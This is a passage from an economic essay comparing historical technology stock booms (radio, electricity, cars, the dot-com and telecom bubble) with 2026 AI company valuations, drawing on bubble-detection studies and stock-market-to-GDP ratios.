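By September 1929 the shares on the New York Stock Exchange were worth about $90 billion, or 86% of American GDP. Much of investors' excitement was about electricity, cars and radio. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading companies, fell 89% from its 1929 peak by July 1932 and did not regain that peak until November 1954.

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was investors' favourite technology company during the 1920s boom. It made and sold radio sets, owned the NBC broadcasting network and controlled patents that other manufacturers needed. Its shares rose from $85 to $420 during 1928, although it had never paid a dividend on them. After a five-for-one split, they peaked in 1929 at about $115, or 73 times that year's earnings per share. At that price the company was worth roughly $750 million, or 0.7% of GDP.

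Suppose RCA's shareholders in 1929 wanted a return of 10% a year and expected no dividends for ten years. To justify its 1929 share price, the company would have to be worth $1.95 billion by 1939. At 15 times earnings, it would need an annual profit of $130 million, which would require about $1.5 billion in revenue at its 1929 profit margin of about 9%. In 1929, Americans spent only about $840 million on radio sets and parts from all manufacturers.

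RCA's revenue was about $180 million in 1929, $67 million in 1932 and $110 million in 1939. It first passed $1 billion in 1955, by which time the company was also selling televisions. The shares fell 98% from their 1929 peak, to $2.50 in 1932. RCA paid its first dividend on them in 1937, and the price did not return to that peak until the 1960s.

The Great Depression accounts for part of this, because American GDP fell by 45% in dollar terms between 1929 and 1933. But radio kept spreading, from about 40% of American households in 1930 to 83% in 1940. Investors had overestimated what RCA could charge for radio, not how widely people would adopt it.

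Competition drove the price of a typical radio down by more than half in the early 1930s, and Philco, a battery company that had recently begun making radios, became the largest seller. RCA's patents entitled it to a royalty of 7.5% on its rivals' sales, which it later cut to 5%. AI developers might hope to earn this kind of income from drugs designed with their models, but it wasn't nearly enough to support RCA's share price. In 1930 the government also sued RCA and its largest shareholders, General Electric and Westinghouse, for restricting competition, and the two shareholders had to give up their stakes.

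Electricity followed a similar course. Power companies spent a little under 1% of GDP a year on construction in the late 1920s, and the proportion of homes with electricity rose from 35% in 1920 to 68% in 1930. Investors bought much of the industry through holding companies, which owned shares in other holding companies and borrowed at every level. For example, a holding company might borrow $25 million towards buying all the shares of a power company with $100 million of assets and $50 million of debt. A 25% fall in the value of the assets would then wipe out the holding company's shareholders. The largest such group, run by Samuel Insull, collapsed in 1932. The Dow Jones index of utility shares had lost more than 90% by 1942, although Americans were using more electricity than ever.

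Shareholders who chose well did better with cars. The United States had about 250 carmakers in 1908 and only 44 by 1929, when three companies made most of the cars. An investor who had spread money across the carmakers of 1908 would have seen most of them disappear. General Motors, however, earned $248 million in 1929, barely made a profit in 1932 and paid dividends throughout the Depression. In 1955 it became the first American company to earn more than $1 billion in a year. The car industry shows that a few companies can keep large profits from a new technology for decades if the cost of competing drives out the rest.

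### The internet and telecoms in the late 1990s

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, closed at 5,048 on 10 March 2000. The companies in it were worth about $6.7 trillion, or 65% of American GDP. By 9 October 2002 the index had fallen 78%, to 1,114. It did not close above its old peak until April 2015, or until about 2018 after adjusting for inflation.

Internet companies in the narrow sense were a small part of this. At the peak, about 400 of them were together worth roughly $1 trillion, or $1.3 trillion by the broadest counts. Their combined revenue was about $27 billion a year, so investors paid more than $35 for each dollar of sales, and the companies as a group were losing money. Nordhaus attributed such prices to the belief that innovators would keep most of the benefit they created.

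Investment was heaviest in telecommunications, where it peaked at a little over 1% of American GDP. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow almost 13-fold in a year and about 300,000-fold in five years. It was actually doubling about once a year, which is 32-fold growth over five years. Companies that believed the WorldCom figure laid fibre-optic cable as fast as they could, although there was little reason to lay more at the actual growth rate.

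Odlyzko puts the cost of the new American long-distance fibre networks at around $100 billion, and considers the mistake more glaring than the railway investors' mistake. Most of the fibre lay unused for years. The owners competed to fill it, prices collapsed, and many owners went bankrupt.

### Cisco, WorldCom and Amazon

Three of the best-known companies of the boom lost around nine tenths of their value or more, for different reasons.

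Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, briefly became the most valuable company in the world in March 2000. It was worth about $555 billion, which was 5.4% of American GDP and about 200 times its yearly profit. Cisco earned $7.8 billion in 2010. It would have needed to earn about $72 billion that year to give investors who bought at that price a return of 10% a year over ten years, assuming it paid no dividends and its shares ended at 20 times profit.

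Cisco's revenue doubled from $19 billion in 2000 to $40 billion in 2010, and had tripled by 2025. But many of its customers in 2000 were telecoms companies spending borrowed money, and in 2001 it had to write off more than $2 billion of equipment it could not sell. Its shares fell 89% and did not close above their 2000 record until December 2025. An investor who bought at the peak and held for those 25 years earned only dividends, worth about a fifth of the purchase price.

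WorldCom was worth about $180 billion in 1999, and had grown by buying competitors with its own expensive shares. When revenue stopped growing, its executives recorded ordinary running costs as investment, which made profits look higher. The company filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, and its shareholders lost everything. Investigators eventually found about $11 billion of false entries. As with Hudson's railways, the business was already earning less than investors expected when the fraud began.

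Amazon's shares fell 94%, from a close of $107 in December 1999 to $6 less than two years later. The company survived partly because it had borrowed almost $700 million from European investors in February 2000, a month before the market peaked. Its shares did not regain their old high until October 2009. By then its yearly revenue had grown 15-fold, from $1.6 billion to about $24 billion.

Amazon grew by an average of 31% a year over that decade. Peterson calculates that Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by 33% to 52% a year for a decade to justify a $2 trillion price. Anthropic would have to grow faster than Amazon, one of the most successful survivors of the internet boom, while starting from nearly 30 times as much revenue.

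### Did the internet eventually justify the prices?

The internet now seems at least as important as its promoters predicted. Online sales were about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 and are about 16% today. In November 2026 Alphabet was worth $3.34 trillion and Amazon $2.64 trillion, each at least twice the peak value of the whole internet sector. Investors in 2000 therefore seem to have paid too little.

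The comparison is less impressive after adjusting for economic growth. The sector was worth $1 trillion to $1.3 trillion in 2000, or 10% to 13% of American GDP. Alphabet is worth 10% of today's GDP and Amazon 8%. Relative to the economy, the two together are worth more than the sector was, but neither is clearly worth more on its own. Both also have large businesses, such as renting out computers, that few people in 2000 had in mind.

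A more serious problem is that investors in 2000 could not buy most of today's winners. Google (now part of Alphabet) went public in 2004, the year Facebook (now Meta) was founded. Of the American internet companies that later became giants, Amazon was the main one already public, and it made up only about 2% of the sector's value in March 2000.

Suppose an investor put $100 into the whole sector that month, in proportion to each company's market value, and every company except Amazon became worthless. Amazon's shares have since risen about 74-fold, so the investor would now have between $130 and $170, depending on how broadly one defines the sector. That is a return of at most 2% a year, less than inflation. In the S&P 500, $100 would have grown to about $520, even without dividends.

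Some of the other companies survived, so the real result was somewhat better than this. Still, the sector eventually became worth more than it had been at its peak without rewarding the people who bought at that peak. Later entrants took much of the value, and they benefited from cheap fibre and second-hand equipment that earlier investors had paid for. Users gained even more, since search, maps, video and e-mail were free.

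Investors in 2000 could have correctly forecast the internet industry's captured share θ for 2026 and still have lost money. They also needed to know how much of θ would go to companies whose stock they could already buy.

### How much profit AI companies already make

The leading AI company is far larger relative to the economy than the leading companies in earlier technology booms were, but its shares are much cheaper relative to its profit.

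| Company | Value at peak | Relative to US GDP | Multiple of yearly profit | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA, 1929 | $0.75 billion | 0.7% | 73 | 98% by 1932 |
| Cisco, 2000 | $555 billion | 5.4% | about 200 | 89% by 2002 |
| Nvidia, 2026 | $5.8 trillion | 18% | about 24 | 47.5% by 20 November, then a partial recovery |

Nvidia's multiple is based on its latest quarterly operating profit, multiplied by four, less 21% for tax. At the share price of 25 November, the multiple is only about 15. For shareholders who bought Cisco at its peak to earn 10% a year over a decade, assuming a final multiple of 20, its profit would have had to grow about 26-fold. On the same assumptions, Nvidia's profit would have to roughly triple to justify the October peak, or almost double to justify the November price.

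Nvidia therefore needs much less growth than Cisco did, but its present profits may not last. Railway dividends also looked healthy in 1847, but by 1850 they had fallen by more than half. Cisco's sales fell when its customers ran out of money to invest, and most of Nvidia's revenue also comes from an investment boom.

The developers look much more like the internet companies of 2000. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $3 trillion in early December, around 26 times their combined yearly revenue, and as a pair they were losing money. But their revenue, at about $118 billion a year, is more than four times the combined revenue of the 400 internet companies, without adjusting for inflation.

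Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 12-fold in a year, while British railways took seven years to increase theirs two and a half times. Customers are also already paying for AI, whereas in 2000 it was uncertain whether many companies would find customers willing to pay. But fast growth has misled investors before. Railway revenue rose about tenfold after the boom of the 1830s, and investors in 1845 paid prices that assumed another tenfold rise, which did not come.

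### How long the equipment lasts

Railway tunnels and embankments from the 1840s were still in use a century later, and fibre laid in 2000 can carry traffic today. AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner. If a quarter of the remaining equipment is lost each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, only 24% is left after five years. Buildings and power connections last longer but make up less of the cost.

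The short life of AI chips both hurts and helps shareholders. AI companies have to earn back their money quickly because they cannot wait decades for demand to catch up, as a railway could. If a data centre's chips cost $10 billion and last four years, it needs to recover $2.5 billion a year before it earns any return. But a surplus of chips would also disappear within a few years if companies stopped buying. Surplus railway lines competed with one another for generations, which helped hold returns down to 4% or 5%.

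An AI crash would leave less for users and later companies than the telecom crash did. Fibre that a bankrupt company had laid in 1999 was still useful to a start-up in 2004, but chips bought in 2026 would be of little use by 2031. Trained models and research methods might stay useful for longer, especially if the developers publish them.

### Who owns AI

Railway investment came from thousands of individuals and hundreds of companies. In November 1845 *The Times* published a list of 1,263 proposed railways that would together have cost £563 million, more than Britain produced in a year. No investor could see that the plans made no sense together, and nobody could stop the construction once Parliament had approved so many lines.

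Five American companies make most of today's AI investment. Each has other profitable businesses, so a mistake is less likely to bankrupt it than it was to bankrupt a railway or a telecoms start-up. They can also change their plans quickly, which could limit overbuilding but would hurt their suppliers. Hyperscalers provide 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so if they halved their purchases and other customers bought as much as before, that revenue would fall by 28%.

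The most valuable AI developers have also stayed private for longer. Amazon was worth about $440 million when it went public in 1997, so ordinary investors could share in almost all of its growth. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed, and the gains up to that point had gone to founders, employees and early backers.

The size of the economy matters much more to a company that lists at $1.5 trillion. Amazon's market value has risen about 6,000-fold in 29 years. If Anthropic's did the same, it would reach $9,000 trillion in 2055, and at an r − g of 5% the company would need free cash flow of $450 trillion a year. World output would be only about $400 trillion by then if it grew 4% a year. A tenfold rise, to $15 trillion, would require free cash flow of less than 0.2% of that output, but shareholders would earn only about 8% a year before dividends over the 29 years.

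## How often do such booms end in a crash, and does market value return to its old ratio to GDP?

Railways, radio and the internet are famous booms partly because their share prices collapsed. To avoid choosing cases by how they ended, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, searched for every American industry whose shares had at least doubled within two years and counted how many then crashed. The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who argues that nobody has found a reliable way to identify a bubble before it bursts.

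### What happens after prices double

The study covers share prices in 48 American industries from 1926 to 2014, and finds that 21 of 40 booms (53%) ended in a crash. A boom meant that an industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. A crash meant a fall of 40% or more, starting at any point in the next two years. An industry's usual chance of a crash over any two years was 14%.

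Crashes were more likely after larger rises. In the table, a "further boom" means a return at least 40% above that of safe government debt over the next two years.

| Rise in two years | American cases | Crashed | Further boom | Foreign cases | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | 74 | 53% |
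| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | 51 | 67% |

The foreign cases, from 1987 to 2012, show the same pattern more weakly, partly because the baseline crash rate was higher abroad (24%).

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% over two years and the other 19 gained 46%, so someone who bought all 40 roughly broke even. The whole market was also roughly flat in those periods, so switching to other shares wouldn't have helped. Safe government debt would have returned about 10 percentage points more.

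Investors who sold early also missed gains. On average, prices in the industries that crashed peaked six months after they had first doubled, and rose another 30% in that time. Software stocks passed the threshold three times. After August 1978 they gained another 128% in two years, and after October 1992 another 42%. After March 1999 they rose another 59% and then crashed.

Nvidia's recent history is similar, although Nvidia is one company and not an industry. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, report that its shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, when the company was worth about $3.6 trillion. Someone who bought then had gained about 60% by the October 2026 peak, but had lost that gain by 25 November 2026.

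### Which booms crash

Greenwood and colleagues also looked for features that distinguished the booms that crashed. Before a crash, prices tended to swing more and rise more abruptly. More companies issued new shares, younger companies' shares rose faster than older ones', and prices rose relative to profits. Several of these features also helped predict low returns, even after an adjustment for testing many at once.

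In the American data, fast sales growth did not distinguish booms that crashed from those that didn't, though it had some predictive power in other countries. Judging by this record, Anthropic's 12-fold rise in quarterly revenue is weak evidence that its shareholders will avoid a crash.

The price-to-earnings ratio best supports the case for AI valuations, because earnings rose about as fast as share prices in 2026. That support holds only if the profits outlast the investment boom.

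### How much can 40 cases show?

If the 40 cases were independent, the true chance of a crash after a doubling could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 67%. For the 15 largest rises, the range is about 55% to 93%. The uncertainty is greater than these ranges suggest because the cases overlap. The 21 crashes fall into about eight periods, and four of the crashes, in cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities, followed the boom of the late 1920s.

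Most of the cases, including tobacco, restaurants and coal, also had little to do with a new technology. Shares in some technology industries doubled without crashing in the next two years, including those of aircraft makers four times between 1939 and 1976. Few people write histories of those booms, so anyone who learns about technology shares from famous cases will overestimate how often technology booms end in a crash.

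Technologies that changed the whole economy are rarer still. The three examples are railways, the group of inventions that excited investors in the 1920s, and the internet. All three had a crash, but that would happen one time in eight even if only half of such revolutions ended in one. The electronics boom of the early 1960s and the biotechnology boom of the 1980s also ended badly, but adding them doesn't solve the problem of the small sample, since their bad endings are why people remember them as booms.

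So 53% or 80% is a better starting point for AI than the historical average of 14%, but neither is a precise forecast. The figures come from prices alone, so they show that large rises are risky, but not that the size of the economy ends them.

### A boom and bust without a mistake

Campbell and Turner found little evidence that British railway shares crashed because the technology's risk had spread to the whole economy. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, model that explanation and test it on American shares. In the model, a few small companies use a new technology, and nobody knows how much it would raise productivity if everyone adopted it.

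Good results raise expected profits, which pushes prices up. They also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, which makes its risk harder to avoid and so pushes prices down. The first effect is stronger early in a revolution, and the second is stronger late.

A share's beta measures its risk as the percentage it typically moves when the market moves 1%. In the model's simulations, the new companies' beta doubles from 0.75 to 1.5 in the second half of a revolution. Suppose the safe interest rate is 4%, each unit of beta adds five percentage points to the return investors require, and cash flow grows 4% a year. The discount rate then rises from 7.75% to 11.5%, and the gap between it and growth, r − g, doubles from 3.75% to 7.5%. If investors expected this to last, the shares would lose half their value with no change in expected cash flow.

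Investors in the model don't see the fall coming. On average across 50,000 simulated histories, they earn the return they expected, and in most of those histories the technology may never spread. The rise and fall appears when one selects the histories in which the whole economy adopted the technology, as historians do when they study technological revolutions.

Pástor and Veronesi found the expected changes in risk around the internet boom. The Nasdaq's beta doubled from 1 to 2 between 1997 and mid-2002, and the annual volatility of its returns rose from 11% in 1995 to 47% in early 2002. Productivity growth then rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004, as expected if companies had just adopted the internet widely. Similarly, the beta of American railway shares rose sharply in the 1850s, soon after the lines crossed the Mississippi, and the shares fell further than others up to 1857.

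Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code and found a more basic problem. The fall in prices depends on the simplifying assumption that the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on one date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, so risk jumps and prices drop. If companies can adopt whenever they like, each piece of good news only brings adoption somewhat closer. Risk then rises gradually, profits outweigh it, and share prices climb throughout the revolution.

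Pástor and Veronesi reported that flexible timing made little difference, but they looked at the ratio of share price to the companies' capital. That ratio falls with or without flexible timing. With flexible timing, it falls because capital grows faster than the share price, so shareholders lose nothing.

The two explanations also imply different paths for profits. If good news about the technology raised risk and burst the bubble, profits should have been improving as internet shares fell, but Gutierrez and Ready found that profits dropped sharply. In the AI boom, share prices and profits rose together from October 2022 to the end of 2025, even though roughly 70% of firms in one survey were already using AI.

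The fall in Nvidia's shares in November 2026 was closer to the pattern that Pástor and Veronesi's theory requires, because it came just after the company reported record revenue. But investors were also reacting to the accounting inquiry and the chief executive's departure, which had little to do with how widely the economy would adopt AI.

### Tests for a bubble in AI shares

Another group of economists and statisticians looks for bubbles in the way a price moves. The usual test estimates δ in an equation such as

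xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where xₜ is today's price, xₜ₋₁ is yesterday's, μ is a constant and uₜ is a random change. If δ is 1, the price wanders at random. If δ is above 1, each rise tends to lead to a larger one, and the price is called explosive. The test repeats the estimate as each new day of data arrives, and flags a bubble when δ is further above 1 than chance would normally produce.

A common version of the test assumes that the typical size of random price changes stays constant. This doesn't hold for AI shares, which go through calm and volatile periods, and a volatile period can look like an explosive one. Sarkar and Wells corrected for these changes in volatility and tested 12 large technology and chip companies.

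| Company | Explosive period in the corrected test |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | from October 2025, still under way when the data ended in 2026 |
| TSMC | from September 2025, still under way |
| Micron | from October 2025, still under way |
| Nvidia | roughly the first eight months of 2024 |
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Broadcom, Palantir | shorter periods |
| Meta, ASML | brief periods, too weak for the overall test |
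| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon | none |

The results depend heavily on the choice of test. For 2022 to 2026, the older test flags 11 of the 12 companies and the corrected one flags six. For 2018 to 2020, the older test flags 10 of the 11 companies then listed, and the corrected one flags only Tesla. The paper's dates for Nvidia also vary, and elsewhere it gives November 2023 to September 2024.

The corrected results are not very strong either. Sarkar and Wells set the threshold so that about one stock in ten would cross it by chance, so one false alarm among 12 companies would be unsurprising. They also calculated a 95% range for each company's δ over 2022 to 2026, and only Micron's lay entirely above 1.

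Tests of the whole Nasdaq index also give conflicting results. Sarkar and Wells found no bubble in it between 2020 and 2026, although they found one from April 1995 to September 2000 with the same method. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) also finds no bubble from 2020 to 2025, using a standard test on monthly prices since 1975. It cites a 2025 study by Basele and colleagues, who applied the same test to a shorter period and found explosive prices in both the Nasdaq and the seven largest technology shares.

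### Why explosive growth does not prove overpricing

A price can rise at an increasing rate because investors keep learning good news. Suppose r is 9% and investors raise their estimate of g in equal steps, from 4% to 5%, 6% and 7%. A dollar of next year's cash flow is then worth $20, $25, $33 and $50. The price rises by 25%, then 33%, then 50%, although it is correct at every step given what investors know. Growth of 7% could not last forever, but a long period of fast growth would have a similar effect.

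The test can also make the opposite error, passing a share that costs twice what it is worth if its price rises at a steady, ordinary pace.

Showing that a share is overpriced requires an estimate of what it is worth, and that estimate depends heavily on r − g, the discount rate minus the growth rate. A price that is double the estimated value when r − g is 5% equals the estimated value when r − g is 2.5%. Fama calls this the joint hypothesis problem, because every test of whether prices are right is also a test of the analyst's assumptions.

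Detecting a bubble is also a poor signal to sell. Nvidia's shares continued to rise after the test indicated that their bubble had ended. In the 1990s, the first signal of a bubble came in April 1995. The crash of 2000 to 2002 took the Nasdaq back only to its 1996 level, so someone who sold in April 1995 and stayed out would have missed a gain that remained after the crash.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, therefore recommend combining such tests with estimates of cash flow, measures of investor enthusiasm and checks on whether spending is paying off. From evidence up to May 2026, they conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it. They are most suspicious of private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They think the largest listed suppliers are much better supported by revenue.

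The price tests show nearly the reverse, since Nvidia, TSMC and Micron are suppliers of this kind. The tests need a long record of daily prices, so they cannot cover OpenAI, and Anthropic had been listed for only about two weeks by early December 2026.

### Does the ratio to GDP return to its old level?

Kuvshinov and Zimmermann found that from 1870 to the 1980s, listed shares in 17 advanced economies were worth about a third of GDP on average. The typical ratio doubled between the early 1890s and 1910, fell back after the First World War, rose again in the 1950s and sank in the 1970s, always returning to about a third. People who expect AI shares to fall often point out that the whole stock market is far above its usual size relative to GDP, which would have been a good argument during that period.

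After 1980, market value stopped returning to its old ratio to GDP. The median ratio rose from 0.2 in 1980 to 1 in 2000, and after the crashes of the early 2000s and 2008 it was still about three times the old average. The ratio rose in all 17 countries, and in every one except Belgium this was the largest lasting change since 1870.

The formula V/Y = θ/(r − g) helps explain why. Listed companies paid dividends of about 1.3% of GDP before 1990, and a market worth a third of GDP implies an r − g of 3.9%. Dividends then doubled relative to GDP in the 1990s, which would raise the ratio to about two thirds at the same r − g. Kuvshinov and Zimmermann estimate that the discount rate also fell, by less than one percentage point. If r − g also fell by 0.8 points, the ratio would reach 84%. Dividends continued to grow in the 2000s. Kuvshinov and Zimmermann calculate that higher payouts alone account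 for about 75% of the rise, and lower discount rates alone for about 10%.

A return to the old ratio would therefore require companies' payouts to fall by half or more relative to GDP, or investors to demand much higher returns. Either could happen, but a high ratio is not evidence that it will, because the old average reflected how much listed companies used to pay their owners.

### Where the money came from

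In the United States, the value of corporate shares per person grew 7.2% a year after inflation between 1989 and 2017, increasing about sevenfold. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) attributes 40% of this growth to income that shifted to shareholders, mainly from employees. Economic growth contributed 25%, investors' greater willingness to bear risk 21%, and lower interest rates 14%. Without the shift in income, share values would have grown about 4.3% a year and slightly more than tripled.

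The exact split is uncertain. In an earlier version of their paper, Lettau, Ludvigson and Greenwald used a different measure of share values and put the shift to shareholders at 54%. Kuvshinov and Zimmermann also trace the money to somewhat different sources. In their 17 countries, listed companies' earnings more than doubled relative to all capital income after 1990, so the whole gain can't have come from workers. Much of it came from lower taxes and interest payments.

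Both studies show that the share of output that owners capture can rise substantially and stay high for decades. If AI moves more income from workers to shareholders, the ratio of market value to GDP could settle at a higher level.

But it cannot keep rising this way forever, because a company's tax and interest bills cannot fall below zero and wages can be cut only once. The shift in income added about 2.9 percentage points a year to the growth of share values between 1989 and 2017. The record Buffett indicator requires companies' cash flow to be 8.9% of US GDP. If the shift continued at the same pace from that level, cash flow would reach half of GDP in about 60 years and all of it in about 85. Profits from abroad would postpone those dates, but foreign output is limited too.

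Even if the ratio of total market value to GDP stays permanently higher, AI shares could still fall, as internet shares did after March 2000.
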